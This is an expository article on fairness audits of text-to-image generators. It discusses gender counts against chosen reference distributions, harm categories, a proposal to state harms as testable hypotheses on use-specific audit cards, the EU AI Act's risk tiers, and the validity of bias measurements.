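# Treating harms as testable hypotheses in fairness audits of image generators

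## What a fairness audit of an image generator measures

Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion, DALL-E and Midjourney produce pictures from a written request, called a prompt. People use them for advertising, teaching material and news illustration as well as for fun. A prompt rarely specifies everything in the picture. For example, "a photo of a surgeon" doesn't specify whether the surgeon is a man or a woman, so the model fills in that detail from patterns in its training data, often the same way nearly every time. Federico Bianchi and colleagues showed in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022) that a broad range of prompts led to stereotyped pictures of gender, race, nationality and class.

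Many researchers have run fairness audits of image generators. Most of these are output audits, in which the auditor generates many images from chosen prompts and measures who appears in them and how they are portrayed. The result is usually a number that measures how far the mix of people in the images differs from a mix the auditor takes as the standard. Whether that difference amounts to a harm is a separate and contested question.

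### How an output audit runs

The auditor first chooses prompts that do not specify the trait under study. If the prompt does not mention gender, any gender imbalance in the images comes from the model. The prompts usually name occupations. Even the larger benchmarks consist mostly of occupation prompts, according to *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025). *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) used 20 occupations, each in five wordings, such as "a photo of a…" and "a headshot of a…".

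An auditor generates a batch of images for each prompt, because the same prompt gives a different image on each run and a single image shows very little. Gupta and Brown made 20 images per wording on each of four versions of Stable Diffusion, 8,000 in all. The next step is to label the people shown. Gupta and Brown used DeepFace, a program that assigns each face to "man" or "woman"; other auditors use human labellers, or have a second model describe the image and then search the description for terms like "woman". Such labels record only how a face looks to the labeller, because a generated person has no actual gender.

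What remains is arithmetic. In the notation of Jaiswal, Arjaria and colleagues (2026), in *T2I-BiasBench*, the share of images that carry a label *a*, given a prompt *p*, is

P̂(a | p) = (images for prompt p with label a) ÷ (all images for prompt p).

The auditor compares this share with a reference distribution, P*(a | p), the mix of people that the images are supposed to resemble. The gap between the two is the metric deviation. With two groups, subtraction is enough. With more, auditors add up the gaps or use a statistical measure of distance between distributions. Jaiswal and colleagues allow the reference to be uniform, based on real-world data, or based on what one would expect in the context. The auditor has to choose the reference on grounds other than the images themselves.

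### One occupation, three references

*Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias* (Sim, Brigham and colleagues, 2025) describes a small audit run in spring 2024 to obtain pictures for a set of psychology experiments. The researchers prompted Stable Diffusion XL, a freely available model, for a photo of the face of a software developer and generated 100 images. Amazon's labelling service, Rekognition, labelled 92 of the faces as men and 2 as women, and one researcher checked the labels by eye. The other six images have neither label in the published counts. By comparison, women held 20.3% of software developer jobs in the United States, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

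The deviation is 2 − 20.3 = −18.3 percentage points from the labour statistics and 2 − 50 = −48 points from an equal split of men and women. The second gap is more than two and a half times the first, although the images and labels are the same. The six unlabelled images matter less than the choice of reference, because the gaps would still have been 12.3 and 42 points if all six had shown women. Labelling errors and sampling variation also add some uncertainty, but either would have to be very large to matter as much.

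A third standard is deliberate over-representation of a group that is under-represented in life. Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, illustrate all three standards with a request for ten pictures of chief executives. A model that follows labour statistics shows one woman, one that follows parity shows five, and one that follows affirmative action shows ten. The argument for affirmative action is that showing more of a group for a time, in advertisements for instance, may draw attention to discrimination against it. For the software developers, a target of 100% women would put the deviation at −98 points, and a milder target of 70% would put it at −68. The standard doesn't specify how much to over-represent a group, which may be one reason why Richter and colleagues found it discussed in the literature but not yet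 used as a benchmark. They also mention the trouble Google had when its Gemini system diversified pictures of historical scenes and produced, among other things, indigenous people in German Second World War uniforms.

The choice among the three references can change an audit's conclusion, not just the size of the gap it reports. Women make up 82% of social workers in the American figures that Gupta and Brown used. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the newest of their four models, drew 55% of its social workers as women. That is slightly more than an equal split, well within the sampling error, but 27 points below the workforce share. An auditor who uses parity would leave the model alone, while one who uses labour statistics would ask its developers for many more women, which would move the model further from parity.

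An auditor who uses labour statistics as the benchmark still has to choose which figures to use. The choice makes little difference for software developers. Data USA's *Software developers* puts the women's share at 18.6% for 2024, which would make the deviation −16.6 points. The choice matters much more for the prompt "cleaner", because the American statistics have one category for janitors and building cleaners, about 29% women, and another for maids and housekeeping cleaners, about 89% women. Gupta and Brown's models drew between 8% and 20% of cleaners as women, which is 9 to 21 points below the share for janitors and 69 to 81 points below the share for maids. Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46% and advised caution. The models underrepresent women as cleaners under either category, as they point out, but the size of the gap depends on the category. "Scientist" has the same problem,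 since about 20% of American physicists and about 75% of psychologists are women.

Richter and colleagues found in their review that auditors seldom explain why they chose one reference over another. Sometimes the choice is only apparent from the formula. Jaiswal and colleagues report a score called "bias amplification" and read a value above 1 as a sign that a model exaggerates the skew in its training data. But their formula adds up the distances between each group's share and an equal share, without using the training data.

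Measuring the distance between a generator's output and even a well-chosen reference doesn't establish whether the output is fair. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* and proposed separating "bias", a description of a disparity, from "fairness", a norm that an auditor has to state and defend. They found many audits that measured the distance from a stated ideal, but few that specified in advance how much distance was acceptable. Without such a limit, it is hard to decide what to do about a difference of −18.3 points.

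### Representational and allocative harm

When auditors explain why a deviation matters, they usually distinguish between allocative and representational harm. This distinction became common in 2017, when Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, drew it in a keynote at a large machine-learning conference, as Gizmodo reported. Allocative harm occurs when a group is denied opportunities or resources, such as jobs or welfare benefits (*Back to the Communities*, 2025). Representational harm comes from how a group is depicted or from its absence from depictions. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) illustrates both with systems that tie leadership to men. Such systems make women less visible among leaders, which is a representational harm, and may contribute to unfair hiring, which is an allocative harm.

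An image generator does not itself allocate jobs or benefits. Allocative harm occurs only if someone uses the images in a way that affects such a decision, or if the images influence someone who makes one. An audit of the outputs alone therefore cannot establish allocative harm.

Representational harm is harder to place because its definitions differ on whether an image must affect people to be harmful. One widely used definition, quoted in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025), counts a system as harmful in this way when it shows some groups in a worse light than others, demeans them or fails to recognise that they exist. A picture could do any of these things even if nobody had looked at it. Sim and colleagues describe representational harm as unfair depiction that affects people's beliefs about a group and, through those beliefs, the group's experiences and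 status. Under the first definition, showing two women among a hundred software developers might already be a harm, if so few amounts to a failure to recognise women in the trade. Under the second, it is at most the beginning of one. According to *Taxonomizing Representational Harms*, researchers commonly under-specify such definitions, which leads to invalid measurements.

### From a skewed output to an injury

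Suppose the concern is with effects on people's lives. Then a good deal has to happen between a lopsided batch of test images and a person who is worse off:

1. **The pattern appears in the prompts people really use.** Auditors write short, bare prompts. Users often do not: *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems* (2023) examined millions of real prompts and found that they usually combine a subject with terms for the form and the intent of the picture. Occupations may not be the main subject either. In *No Longer Trending on Artstation* (2024) the commonest subjects among Midjourney users were illustrations of women and anime girls. Both studies are old for this field, and habits may have changed.
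2. **Someone selects images and publishes them.** A picture editor can discard nine men and keep the one woman, or do the reverse. The editor can also change the prompt. Sim and colleagues obtained 50 pictures of women for each occupation by adding the word "woman". What people publish may therefore look quite unlike what the model produces by default, and it needs its own measurement. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) reports one such attempt, an estimate of the age and gender of 29,073 figures in images that users had shared on the website CivitAI.
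3. **People see the published images.** It matters who they are, how many pictures they see, and what other pictures of the same occupation surround them.
4. **Beliefs or decisions change.** A viewer comes to think of programming as men's work, say, or rates a female applicant lower.
5. **Someone is worse off.** An applicant loses an interview, or a student drops a course she would have taken.

The audit of software developers measured none of these. No user chose the prompt, and nobody published the pictures. The audit established only the starting point, a strong skew towards men in one model's response to one wording. The skew is probably not a fluke, since Gupta and Brown later found that 97% to 100% of the computer programmers drawn by Stable Diffusion XL and three related models were men.

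Researchers can study the later steps with other methods. Sim and colleagues went on to show images to participants in an experiment and found that the stereotyped pictures did not measurably increase viewers' implicit bias. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) audited 27 generators and then ran a simulated hiring task with 570 people. Participants who had seen generated faces chosen for their attractiveness then rated photographs of real applicants as less hireable. An audit that only counted who appears in the generated images would have missed this effect, because the applicants who were rated lower did not appear in them.

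Few evaluations of image generators measure a change in the people who look at the images. *Context Matters* (Luna, Wu and colleagues, 2026) catalogued published methods for evaluating gender bias in these systems, and only one of its 38 entries, the experiment by Sim and colleagues, measures such a change. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap across AI systems of all kinds. It collected 791 measures from 257 articles on AI ethics, with a search that ended in February 2024, and found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one part of a system, such as its output, to a harm that users later experienced. None of the 104 measures linked to representational harm covered users' interaction with a system.

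Rismani and colleagues borrow the term "hazard" from safety engineering for a condition in which some property of a system has moved outside its expected range and could lead to harm. A wet floor is a hazard even if nobody slips, and it is worth measuring because someone might. The term fits the shortage of women in the pictures of software developers, but an auditor who uses it must still say what range was expected and why, which depends on the choice of reference. Calling the shortage a harm also requires evidence of effects such as changed beliefs or lost interviews, unless the auditor holds that the depiction is itself the injury. In that case, the auditor must explain what makes this set of pictures demeaning or erasing, which a count of men and women does not do.

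Luna and colleagues do not infer real-world harm from metric deviations alone. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) asks those who design a measurement to justify how large a difference must be, in the particular context, before it is no longer trivial. An auditor cannot establish harm or justify that threshold from 100 generated faces alone. The auditor would also need to know who would have wanted pictures of software developers, for what purpose, and what the people who saw them would have done differently.

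## The proposal to state harms as hypotheses about a particular use

In 2026, Luna and colleagues presented an auditing method at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing. The method is based on the difference between a metric deviation and a harm. They write, "we treat harms as hypotheses." An auditor starts with one particular use of an image generator, asks which harms that use could cause, and only then decides what to measure. The method deals with gender bias, though they expect it to extend to other traits.

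A harm hypothesis, in the full sense, is a testable claim that a specific output pattern harms specific people in a specific way in a particular deployment context. The context covers who uses the system, for what purpose, who sees the images and what decisions they may affect. "The model draws few women as software developers" describes an output pattern but doesn't specify a use or who is worse off. A harm hypothesis about that pattern, which could turn out to be false, is "Girls who see these pictures in a careers leaflet become less likely to choose a computing course."

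### From a use to a choice of metrics

Researchers often report a metric without explaining how to interpret the result in different uses. Luna and colleagues start with the deployment context, because it determines which bias patterns matter. The auditor uses those patterns to form hypotheses about harm, and the hypotheses determine which kinds of metric the auditor needs.

Suppose a model draws a man whenever the prompt leaves gender open. In a police sketch, this default could send investigators after the wrong people. In a vaccination leaflet, it could affect whom readers think of as a doctor, and in a school worksheet, it could affect which jobs children think are open to them. The same pattern could harm different people in each use, and an auditor would need different evidence to test for each harm. Evidence about how detectives use sketches, for example, would not show how worksheets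 affect children.

To support these choices, Luna and colleagues provide a set of example uses, a catalogue of metrics and a list of harms. The example uses follow the risk tiers of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. Luna and colleagues describe these tiers as unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. Forensic images for the police represent high risk, public communication in media and health represents limited risk, and educational and creative images represent minimal risk. The unacceptable tier has no example because the Act bans those uses.

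The catalogue contains 38 evaluation methods from 33 studies published at leading conferences between 2023 and 2025. In 28 of them, researchers label the gender of the people in the images and compare the counts or check the labels against the prompt. Three methods compare embeddings, the lists of numbers a program uses to represent images. In the remaining seven, which Luna and colleagues call "downstream task" methods, researchers give the images to people or to another program, such as a filter that flags sexual content.

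### Five kinds of harm

Luna and colleagues drew candidate harms from academic work on fairness and on the social effects of technology. They kept a category only if it met three conditions:

- Scholars had already established the concept.
- Studies of image generators had observed it, so that the category was not speculative.
- It helped an auditor decide what evidence to collect in a given context.

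Five categories met all three.

| Category | What it covers | Evidence they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Who appears: the images show too many or too few people of one gender, or none | Counts of men and women |
| Stereotyping | Images tie a gender to particular roles, traits or visual cues | Measures of association |
| Dignitary | Demeaning, derogatory or sexualised depictions | Downstream tasks, such as filters for sexual content |
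| Quality of service | The model works less well for one gender, for example by following prompts about women less faithfully | Downstream tasks, such as the match between prompt and image |
| Downstream allocative impact | Images influence decisions about opportunities, institutions' actions, or viewers' beliefs about who belongs in a role | A combination of metrics, interpreted in context |

Luna and colleagues use "representational harm" more narrowly than most of the literature, where the term also covers how a picture portrays a group. They divide the broader meaning among their first three categories and accept that one image can cause several kinds of harm at once.

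The last category is very broad. It includes allocative harm, such as a lost job or a wrongful arrest, and pragmatic harm, a measurable change in viewers' beliefs, attitudes or behaviour towards a group. An auditor would have to track decisions to find allocative harm and test viewers to find pragmatic harm. Luna and colleagues treat all the harms in this category as dependent on how people use the images, and do not attribute them to image generators in general.

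The condition about earlier studies is weaker than it may look, because those studies mostly showed that generators produce certain patterns, such as sexualised pictures of women, but not that the patterns hurt anyone. The work Luna and colleagues cite on effects on viewers includes the experiment by Sim and colleagues, which found no measurable increase in implicit bias.

Experiential harm, the distress or insult that people report when they see an output, has no category of its own. The dignitary category comes closest, since it includes affronts to self-respect. But the tests listed for it rely mainly on software that flags nudity or sexual content, which cannot detect whether anyone felt insulted.

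### The police-sketch card

The auditor records all this on a form that Luna and colleagues call a THUMB card, short for "Text-to-image Harms-informed Use-case-aligned Metrics of gender Bias". Its five fields are the deployment context, a scenario with the bias pattern to expect, example images, the harm hypotheses, and the audit strategy. The card is more practical than general guidance on AI ethics and narrower than a model card, the standard document in which a developer describes a whole model. A company could fill in a THUMB card before launch, and an outside auditor could later use it to check what the company tested and why.

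Luna and colleagues published three example cards. The high-risk one concerns police forces that use a generator to draw suspects from witnesses' descriptions. They assume that such a sketch could influence an investigation without deciding it. They mention a real prototype, Forensic Sketch AIrtist, which alarmed experts because it might worsen the racial and gender biases already in witnesses' descriptions.

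In the scenario, an investigator might ask for a sketch of a robber without stating a gender, and the model might draw a man by default. The model might also add stereotypes. In the example images, whose prompts used words such as "convicted", the arrests looked more aggressive when the suspect was a man, and women appeared in more revealing clothes and in submissive postures.

The hypotheses field lists all five categories of harm, with a short phrase for each. The representational harm is "systematic male defaults", and the stereotyping harm is an association between gender and criminality. Quality of service suffers if the model follows the prompt less closely when the investigator specifies a female suspect. The dignitary harm is a humiliating or sexualised depiction. The downstream harm is that biased images shape how investigators interpret a case.

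Because the stakes are high, Luna and colleagues recommend all three families of metrics. The auditor counts the men and women and compares the shares with each other or with real-world figures. Embeddings may reveal links between gender and crime that the counts miss. The auditor then checks whether safety filters flag one gender more often, and whether the images match the prompts less well for one gender. They also document the generation settings and the labelling software's known errors, and repeat the tests with other wordings and other random starting points.

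This would carefully describe what the generator draws, but it would reveal little about what detectives do with the drawings. Comparing the output with real-world figures also suits this use poorly. If most robbers in a city are men, a generator could match that share exactly and still mislead the police when the robber was a woman. A sketch has to resemble one person, so matching the witness's description probably matters more than matching any population. Witnesses also usually say whether they saw a man or a woman. When they do, the quality-of-service hypothesis is more relevant to police work than the male default, which arises only when the prompt leaves gender open.

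### The public-communication and classroom cards

The limited-risk card covers images for news, advertising and public information. The main concern is the size of the audience. A prompt for patients in a waiting room might produce too few people of one gender. A prompt for a woman doctor who encourages vaccination might produce an image that gets her role wrong, while the same prompt for a man gets it right. Luna and colleagues also noticed make-up and more flattering camera angles in pictures of women, and count these as signs of objectification.

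Luna and colleagues use the same hypotheses as for the police, except that downstream impact becomes an indirect harm, a type they add for cases of broad exposure such as a social media campaign. The audit first compares counts of men and women with a stated target, then moves to embedding tests and downstream tasks. They ask for repeatable tests and clear reporting here, but not the level of assurance that formal certification would need.

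The minimal-risk card covers classroom illustrations and creative work such as game characters. Its examples of harm include nurses and doctors who always have the stereotypical gender, female game characters in revealing clothes, and a prompt for an unsmiling teacher that works for men but produces smiling women. A light audit is enough here. The auditor counts men and women over prompts that suit the curriculum or the game, and adds other tests if there is a particular reason. If the images later reach a wider audience or affect more serious matters, the audit should be stricter.

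The three cards differ less than one would expect from the selection logic. Four of the five harm categories appear on all three cards, and the fifth, downstream impact, is left off the classroom card. The context changes how much testing and documentation Luna and colleagues recommend much more than it changes which harms they tell the auditor to look for.

### Whether the hypotheses could fail

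A hypothesis is useful only if some result would count against it, and most of the published hypotheses do not meet that standard. One of them, "systematic male defaults", describes a pattern in the images and attaches a harm category to it. An auditor who finds the default automatically confirms the hypothesis and so infers harm from a metric deviation, which Luna and colleagues set out to avoid.

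None of the cards gives an effect size, the number of people exposed, or a result that would lead the auditor to drop a hypothesis. The cards therefore leave unclear whether drawing 60% of suspects of unspecified gender as men is a harmful default, or whether it takes 95%. The hypotheses also rarely identify who is harmed. A male default in police sketches could harm innocent men who come under suspicion or victims whose female attacker the police never look for, and an auditor would need different evidence for each.

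The quality-of-service hypothesis is closer to being testable. If a witness describes a woman and the generator draws a man, the tool is less useful to the police, and an auditor can measure how often this happens from the images alone. The hypothesis lacks only a limit on the acceptable difference between the genders.

The downstream hypothesis comes closest to a causal claim, but auditors cannot test it with images alone. For downstream impact in both the police and public communication cases, Luna and colleagues' summary table lists two kinds of output metric and an experiment by Sim and colleagues, the catalogue's only test of viewers. But the audit strategies on those two cards omit the experiment. Only the classroom card's strategy mentions testing viewers' implicit bias, and that card does not include downstream impact among its hypotheses.

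The word "downstream" may have caused some of this confusion, because "downstream allocative impact" refers to what happens to people, while "downstream task" mostly refers to a later step in processing the images. Six of the seven downstream-task methods measure properties of the images, such as which objects appear in them or how well they match a prompt or a user's expectations, so an auditor could run all six without learning anything about an investigation.

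Luna and colleagues partly address the missing thresholds. They adopt the definition of an audit in the international standard ISO 19011, under which auditors compare evidence with criteria fixed in advance. They explain that these criteria come from the purpose of the audit and from an organisation's own policies, tolerance for risk and legal duties, and that the risk tier is not itself a criterion. So the cards are templates, and whoever fills one in should supply the threshold.

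That is reasonable, since a police force and a games studio will tolerate different errors. But the card has no field for a criterion, so an auditor could complete every field and still have no basis for deciding whether the generator passed. A sixth field, completed before the test, could hold the smallest effect of interest, meaning the smallest effect that would change the auditor's decision.

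Luna and colleagues acknowledge that they assembled the framework from earlier research and have not yet validated it as a complete auditing procedure. They suggest studies with developers, auditors and policymakers, which could establish whether the cards are practical and perhaps whether two auditors would fill them in the same way. But establishing whether the harm hypotheses are true would take separate evidence about the people who see the images or depend on them.

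Even in their present form, the cards show what the auditor left untested, which a single bias score does not. Anyone who reads a completed police card can see that the auditor suspected an effect on investigations but collected no evidence about investigators.

### The tiers in the EU AI Act

Luna and colleagues use the risk tier to decide how demanding an audit should be, so it matters whether each use belongs where they put it. They call law enforcement a direct example from Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. Law enforcement as an area is on the list, but suspect sketches are not. In artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, which reproduces the text, point 6 covers AI systems that police use for five purposes:

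- to assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime
- as polygraphs or similar tools
- to evaluate the reliability of evidence
- to assess the risk that someone will offend or reoffend, or to assess personality traits or past criminal behaviour
- to profile people in the course of detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes

A generated sketch could arguably fall under the third entry, on evidence, or the fifth, on profiling. The European Commission's guidance, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Law Enforcement*, places forensic reconstruction and image enhancement outside the entry on evidence, because such tools help human experts without judging how reliable the evidence is. But it counts a system as profiling if the system helps identify suspects from witnesses' descriptions and other personal data, since this singles out individuals. A tool that only turns a description into a face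 does not obviously single anyone out, but it probably would if it also searched police photographs for that face.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out in May and may still change, and its examples are not exhaustive. Cuatrecasas, a law firm, points out that under the draft a system's intended purpose decides its risk tier, and that human involvement does not rule out high-risk status, so a detective's final say over a sketch would not exempt the tool. It seems plausible that a tool for generating suspect sketches would be high-risk, but this is unsettled and may depend on what the supplier sells the tool to do.

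The other two placements look legally sound. The education entries in Annex III cover admission, the evaluation of learning outcomes, the level of education someone should receive, and cheating in tests, but not pictures in teaching materials. The Act's duties for the limited-risk tier concern disclosure, such as telling people that an image comes from AI. They do not include a gender-bias audit, which Luna and colleagues recommend as good practice.

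Their statement that no example applies to the banned tier is out of date. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced that Parliament had approved amendments to the Act in June 2026, including a ban on "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people. According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, the amendments also expand restrictions on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Nudifier apps usually start from a photograph rather than a written prompt, but they are a clear case of dignitary harm from generated images.

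The Council of the EU gave its final approval later in June, as EUbusiness reported in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendments also changed the timetable. On 2 August 2026 the Commission and national authorities began to enforce the Act and its new transparency rules, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the remaining dates:

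- The added bans apply from 2 December 2026. From the same day, a transparency rule covers certain content generators that were on the market before August.
- The rules for high-risk uses in Annex III apply from 2 December 2027.
- The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards for them were late. By October 2026 only one of these standards, on quality management, had appeared. Even if a police sketch generator counts as high-risk, its supplier will have no high-risk duties under the Act for another year.

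More fundamentally, legal tiers may be a poor guide to fairness. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, point out that the Act's criteria for high risk emphasise health and safety more than bias and inequality. They would judge a system by the severity of the harm, whether people can avoid or contest the system, how widely it operates and which groups bear the burden. A picture in a national textbook is minimal-risk under the Act, but it may reach every pupil in a school year, and none of them can opt out, so on two of these four dimensions it would rank above a sketch that three detectives see.

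### Severity weights in HALF

Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, took a different approach and built severity into the score itself. HALF evaluates language models, which produce text. It covers nine areas of application at three levels of potential harm. Medicine, law, recruitment and mental health count as severe and have a weight of 3. Education, recommendations and translation are moderate, with a weight of 2, while news summaries and chatbots are mild, with a weight of 1. Each of twelve datasets gives a model a fairness score *s* between 0 and 1, and the total is a weighted average:

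HALF = 100 × Σ(w × s) ÷ Σw.

Claude 4's scores add up to 3.57 on the six severe datasets, 1.88 on the three moderate ones, and 1.86 on the three mild ones. The weights add up to 27, so the total is 100 × (3 × 3.57 + 2 × 1.88 + 1.86) ÷ 27, or about 60.5. The published figure is 60.7, and rounding probably explains the difference.

Mekky and colleagues report that the weights substantially change the ranking of their eight models. Their main example is GPT-4.1, which has an unweighted score of 60.3, the second highest, and a weighted score of 47.5. However, the twelve scores they list for GPT-4.1 have a plain average of 48.6, which would put it fifth, the same place it has in the weighted ranking. Plain averages of the listed scores for all eight models give almost the same order as the weighted totals. The weights only swap the second and third models, which are about a point apart, and the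 bottom two, which are nearly tied. The published evidence therefore doesn't show that severity weights make much difference to which model ranks as fairest.

The variation between uses is much larger. GPT-4.1 scored 0.77 on movie recommendations and 0.10 on one of the mental health datasets. Llama 3B, a small open model, scored 0.87 on education and 0.16 on recommendations. These models date from 2024 and 2025 and the tests involve text, so the scores do not apply to current image generators. They still support examining one use at a time, because an average would hide differences this large.

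The weights are value judgments, as Mekky and colleagues acknowledge, and a hospital and a school might reasonably choose different ones. They reflect how bad a biased answer could be, but they aren't based on evidence of how often people act on such answers. HALF puts education in the middle level because bias there may reinforce stereotypes over time. Luna and colleagues also mention stereotypes in classroom pictures, but put those pictures in the lowest tier. The two uses differ, since HALF's education test concerns personalised teaching content, but the comparison suggests that the severity of slow, cumulative effects is largely a matter of opinion until someone measures them.

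### Who can supply the context

A method that starts from a particular use is hard to apply to general-purpose models. The company behind an image generator cannot know whether a customer will make police sketches, vaccination leaflets or game characters, so it could not complete most of a THUMB card. It could hardly write a card for every possible customer either.

Raman and colleagues accept that a general-purpose model has no context of its own, so they divide the work between providers and deployers. Providers, who make a model available to others, should study how their design decisions affect fairness and disclose which organisations use the model and in which fields. They should also correct flagrant problems, such as training data in which every depiction of a group is offensive. Deployers, who build the model into a product or use it in their own work, should disclose what they use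 it for, whether they have modified it and, with privacy safeguards, which groups their users belong to. They should also test it before and after launch.

Raman and colleagues do not ask providers to remove all bias in advance, because a change that helps in one use can do damage in another. For example, they say a language model that cannot produce racist language may be unable to find the clauses in old property deeds that once barred people of certain races from owning or occupying a home.

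Under this division, an image generator's provider could run output tests over a wide range of prompts and publish the results with the settings. Deployers would describe the context, state the hypotheses and check the pictures that people select. A publisher of careers leaflets, for example, knows who reads them and which pictures its editors reject, while the model's provider knows neither of these things.

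This seems a good answer for organisations, but it leaves out private users. The EU AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Nobody has the task of supplying context for the pictures that people make at home and post online, though these may be a large share of the generated images that others see.

The proposal also depends on companies disclosing information they may not want to share. Raman and colleagues warn that without this disclosure, providers and deployers can each blame the other when something goes wrong. They think market pressure will not be enough and call for regulation, with lighter duties for small organisations. A single school could not run a proper experiment on its pupils' beliefs, but one well-designed experiment might serve many schools if they used similar pictures with children of similar ages.

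User complaints will not fill the gap either, because people seldom report what is missing. Raman and colleagues note that incident reports miss erasure, the systematic absence of a group, and they recommend combining such reports with audits. A/B testing is the closest to a test of viewers among the eight kinds of evaluation they list. A deployer gives different versions of a product to different users and compares what they do. For example, a recruitment site that illustrates its advertisements with generated pictures could compare how many women apply after seeing mostly men with how many apply after seeing an even mix.

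## Theoretical arguments for and against separating measurement from harm

An auditor can count the women in a set of pictures but cannot observe harm in the same way. To infer harm from the count, the auditor has to assume how the two are related, and that assumption may be false. This is the theoretical case for treating harms as hypotheses. The main objection is that some pictures wrong the people they depict whatever happens afterwards, so evidence about later effects would be irrelevant.

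### Four levels between an idea and a number

Social scientists have measured abstract and disputed concepts, such as ideology and democracy, for more than fifty years. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in their position paper *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, argue that people who evaluate AI systems face the same problem. They adapt a framework from the social sciences with four levels:

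1. **The background concept** is everything that people mean by a term.
2. **The systematised concept** is one explicit definition, with an account of what someone could observe if the concept applied.
3. **The measurement instruments** are the procedures that produce numbers, such as instructions for labellers, classification software and rules for adding up.
4. **The measurements** are the numbers themselves.

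Their running example is text that demeans social groups. The auditor first decides which groups to cover and what "demeaning" means, then lists patterns of language that count, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease. People or software count the patterns in each output, and the auditor adds up the counts. Because the list is separate from the software, someone with no technical training can challenge it. A disabled reader might point out that it omits calling disabled people "inspirational".

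The same steps work for stereotyping in images, though the background concept has several competing meanings. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues (2023), in *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;*, reviewed 90 tests of bias in language models and found that some researchers treat stereotypes as widely held beliefs about a group, while others count only negative beliefs. People also disagree about whether a generalisation that is true on average can be a stereotype. This matters for occupations because most software developers in the United States, for example, are men.

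To systematise the concept, an auditor could adapt the definition in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, by Corvi, Washington and colleagues. An output stereotypes a group if it presents the members as similar to one another and different from other people, and implies that the shared trait is what makes someone a real member. The auditor then needs visible signs of this in pictures, such as how often women appear as nurses and as doctors, whether men and women in the same job differ in clothing, posture or expression, and whether the model draws a woman when asked for a female surgeon.

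The instrument consists of the prompts, the number of images per prompt, the labelling software and the rule for combining the labels. The measurement is a result such as "2 women among 100 software developers".

Many researchers start at the third level. Wallach and colleagues describe this as typical of machine learning, where researchers often go straight from a loose idea to a benchmark's scoring procedure. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which more than half had a contested definition of what they measured or no definition. For slightly less than half, the developers published no argument or evidence that the benchmark measured what they said it did.

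### Where a gender proportion falls short

A proportion measures only one sign of stereotyping, how often a group appears. A model could draw 50 women among 100 doctors and still stereotype them by showing every woman comforting a child and every man performing surgery. In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe a similar problem in software that adds descriptive tags to photographs. Some of these systems tend to tag men with professions and women with features of their appearance. The tags can all be accurate and still suggest that looks matter more for women.

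The rule for combining results across occupations also affects what a score measures. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, used three formulas, each an average over occupations:

- neutrality = average of |share of men − share of women|
- skew = average of (share of men − share of women)
- stereotype = average of (share that fits the occupation's stereotype − share that goes against it)

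They applied these to text, but the arithmetic is the same for pictures. Suppose an auditor tests two image generators on engineers and nurses.

| What the generator draws | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every engineer a man, every nurse a woman | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Every engineer and every nurse a man | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first generator has a perfect skew score although it follows the stereotype every time, and the second has a perfect stereotype score although it never draws a woman. Neutrality doesn't distinguish between them. An auditor worried about stereotyping and one worried about the absence of women would therefore choose different generators from the same pictures.

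Conversely, one number can be evidence of several harms. Katzman and colleagues identify four types of representational harm: stereotyping, demeaning, erasing, and reifying, which means treating social groups as natural and fixed. They also sort existing measurements into five families and find that researchers could use any family to study any harm. Two women among 100 generated developers could be evidence of stereotyping or of erasure, and a reader can't tell from the number which the auditor meant.

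The measurement tool can itself contribute to one of the harms. Software that labels each face "man" or "woman" assumes that gender is visible and has only two values, and Katzman and colleagues give such software as an example of reification. The labels help auditors find a large imbalance, but relying on them leaves non-binary people out of the audit.

### Construct validity and predictive validity

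Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept its users say it captures. No single test can establish it, because auditors have no independent record of the "true" amount of stereotyping to compare with the score. Wallach and colleagues instead describe several kinds of evidence. An auditor can check whether the definition covers the most important parts of the concept and whether the instrument follows the definition. The score should roughly agree with other trusted measures of stereotyping and differ from measures of other things. For example, a measure of demeaning pictures should not simply pick out gloomy ones. The auditor should also consider how others' use of the score would affect people.

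Predictive validity is how well a measurement predicts the outcome it is used to predict. Wallach and colleagues treat it as one more check on the measurement. If a score fails to predict something already known to accompany the concept, the definition or the instrument is probably flawed.

This check is harder to interpret for harms, because the connection between the concept and the outcome is itself uncertain. Suppose a stereotyping score doesn't predict which careers leaflets put girls off computing. The score may be a poor measure of stereotyping, or stereotyped leaflets may not put girls off. An auditor needs separate evidence of construct validity to know which. Accurate predictions wouldn't show that a score measures stereotyping either, since a crude count of the men in each leaflet could predict girls' choices quite well for unknown reasons.

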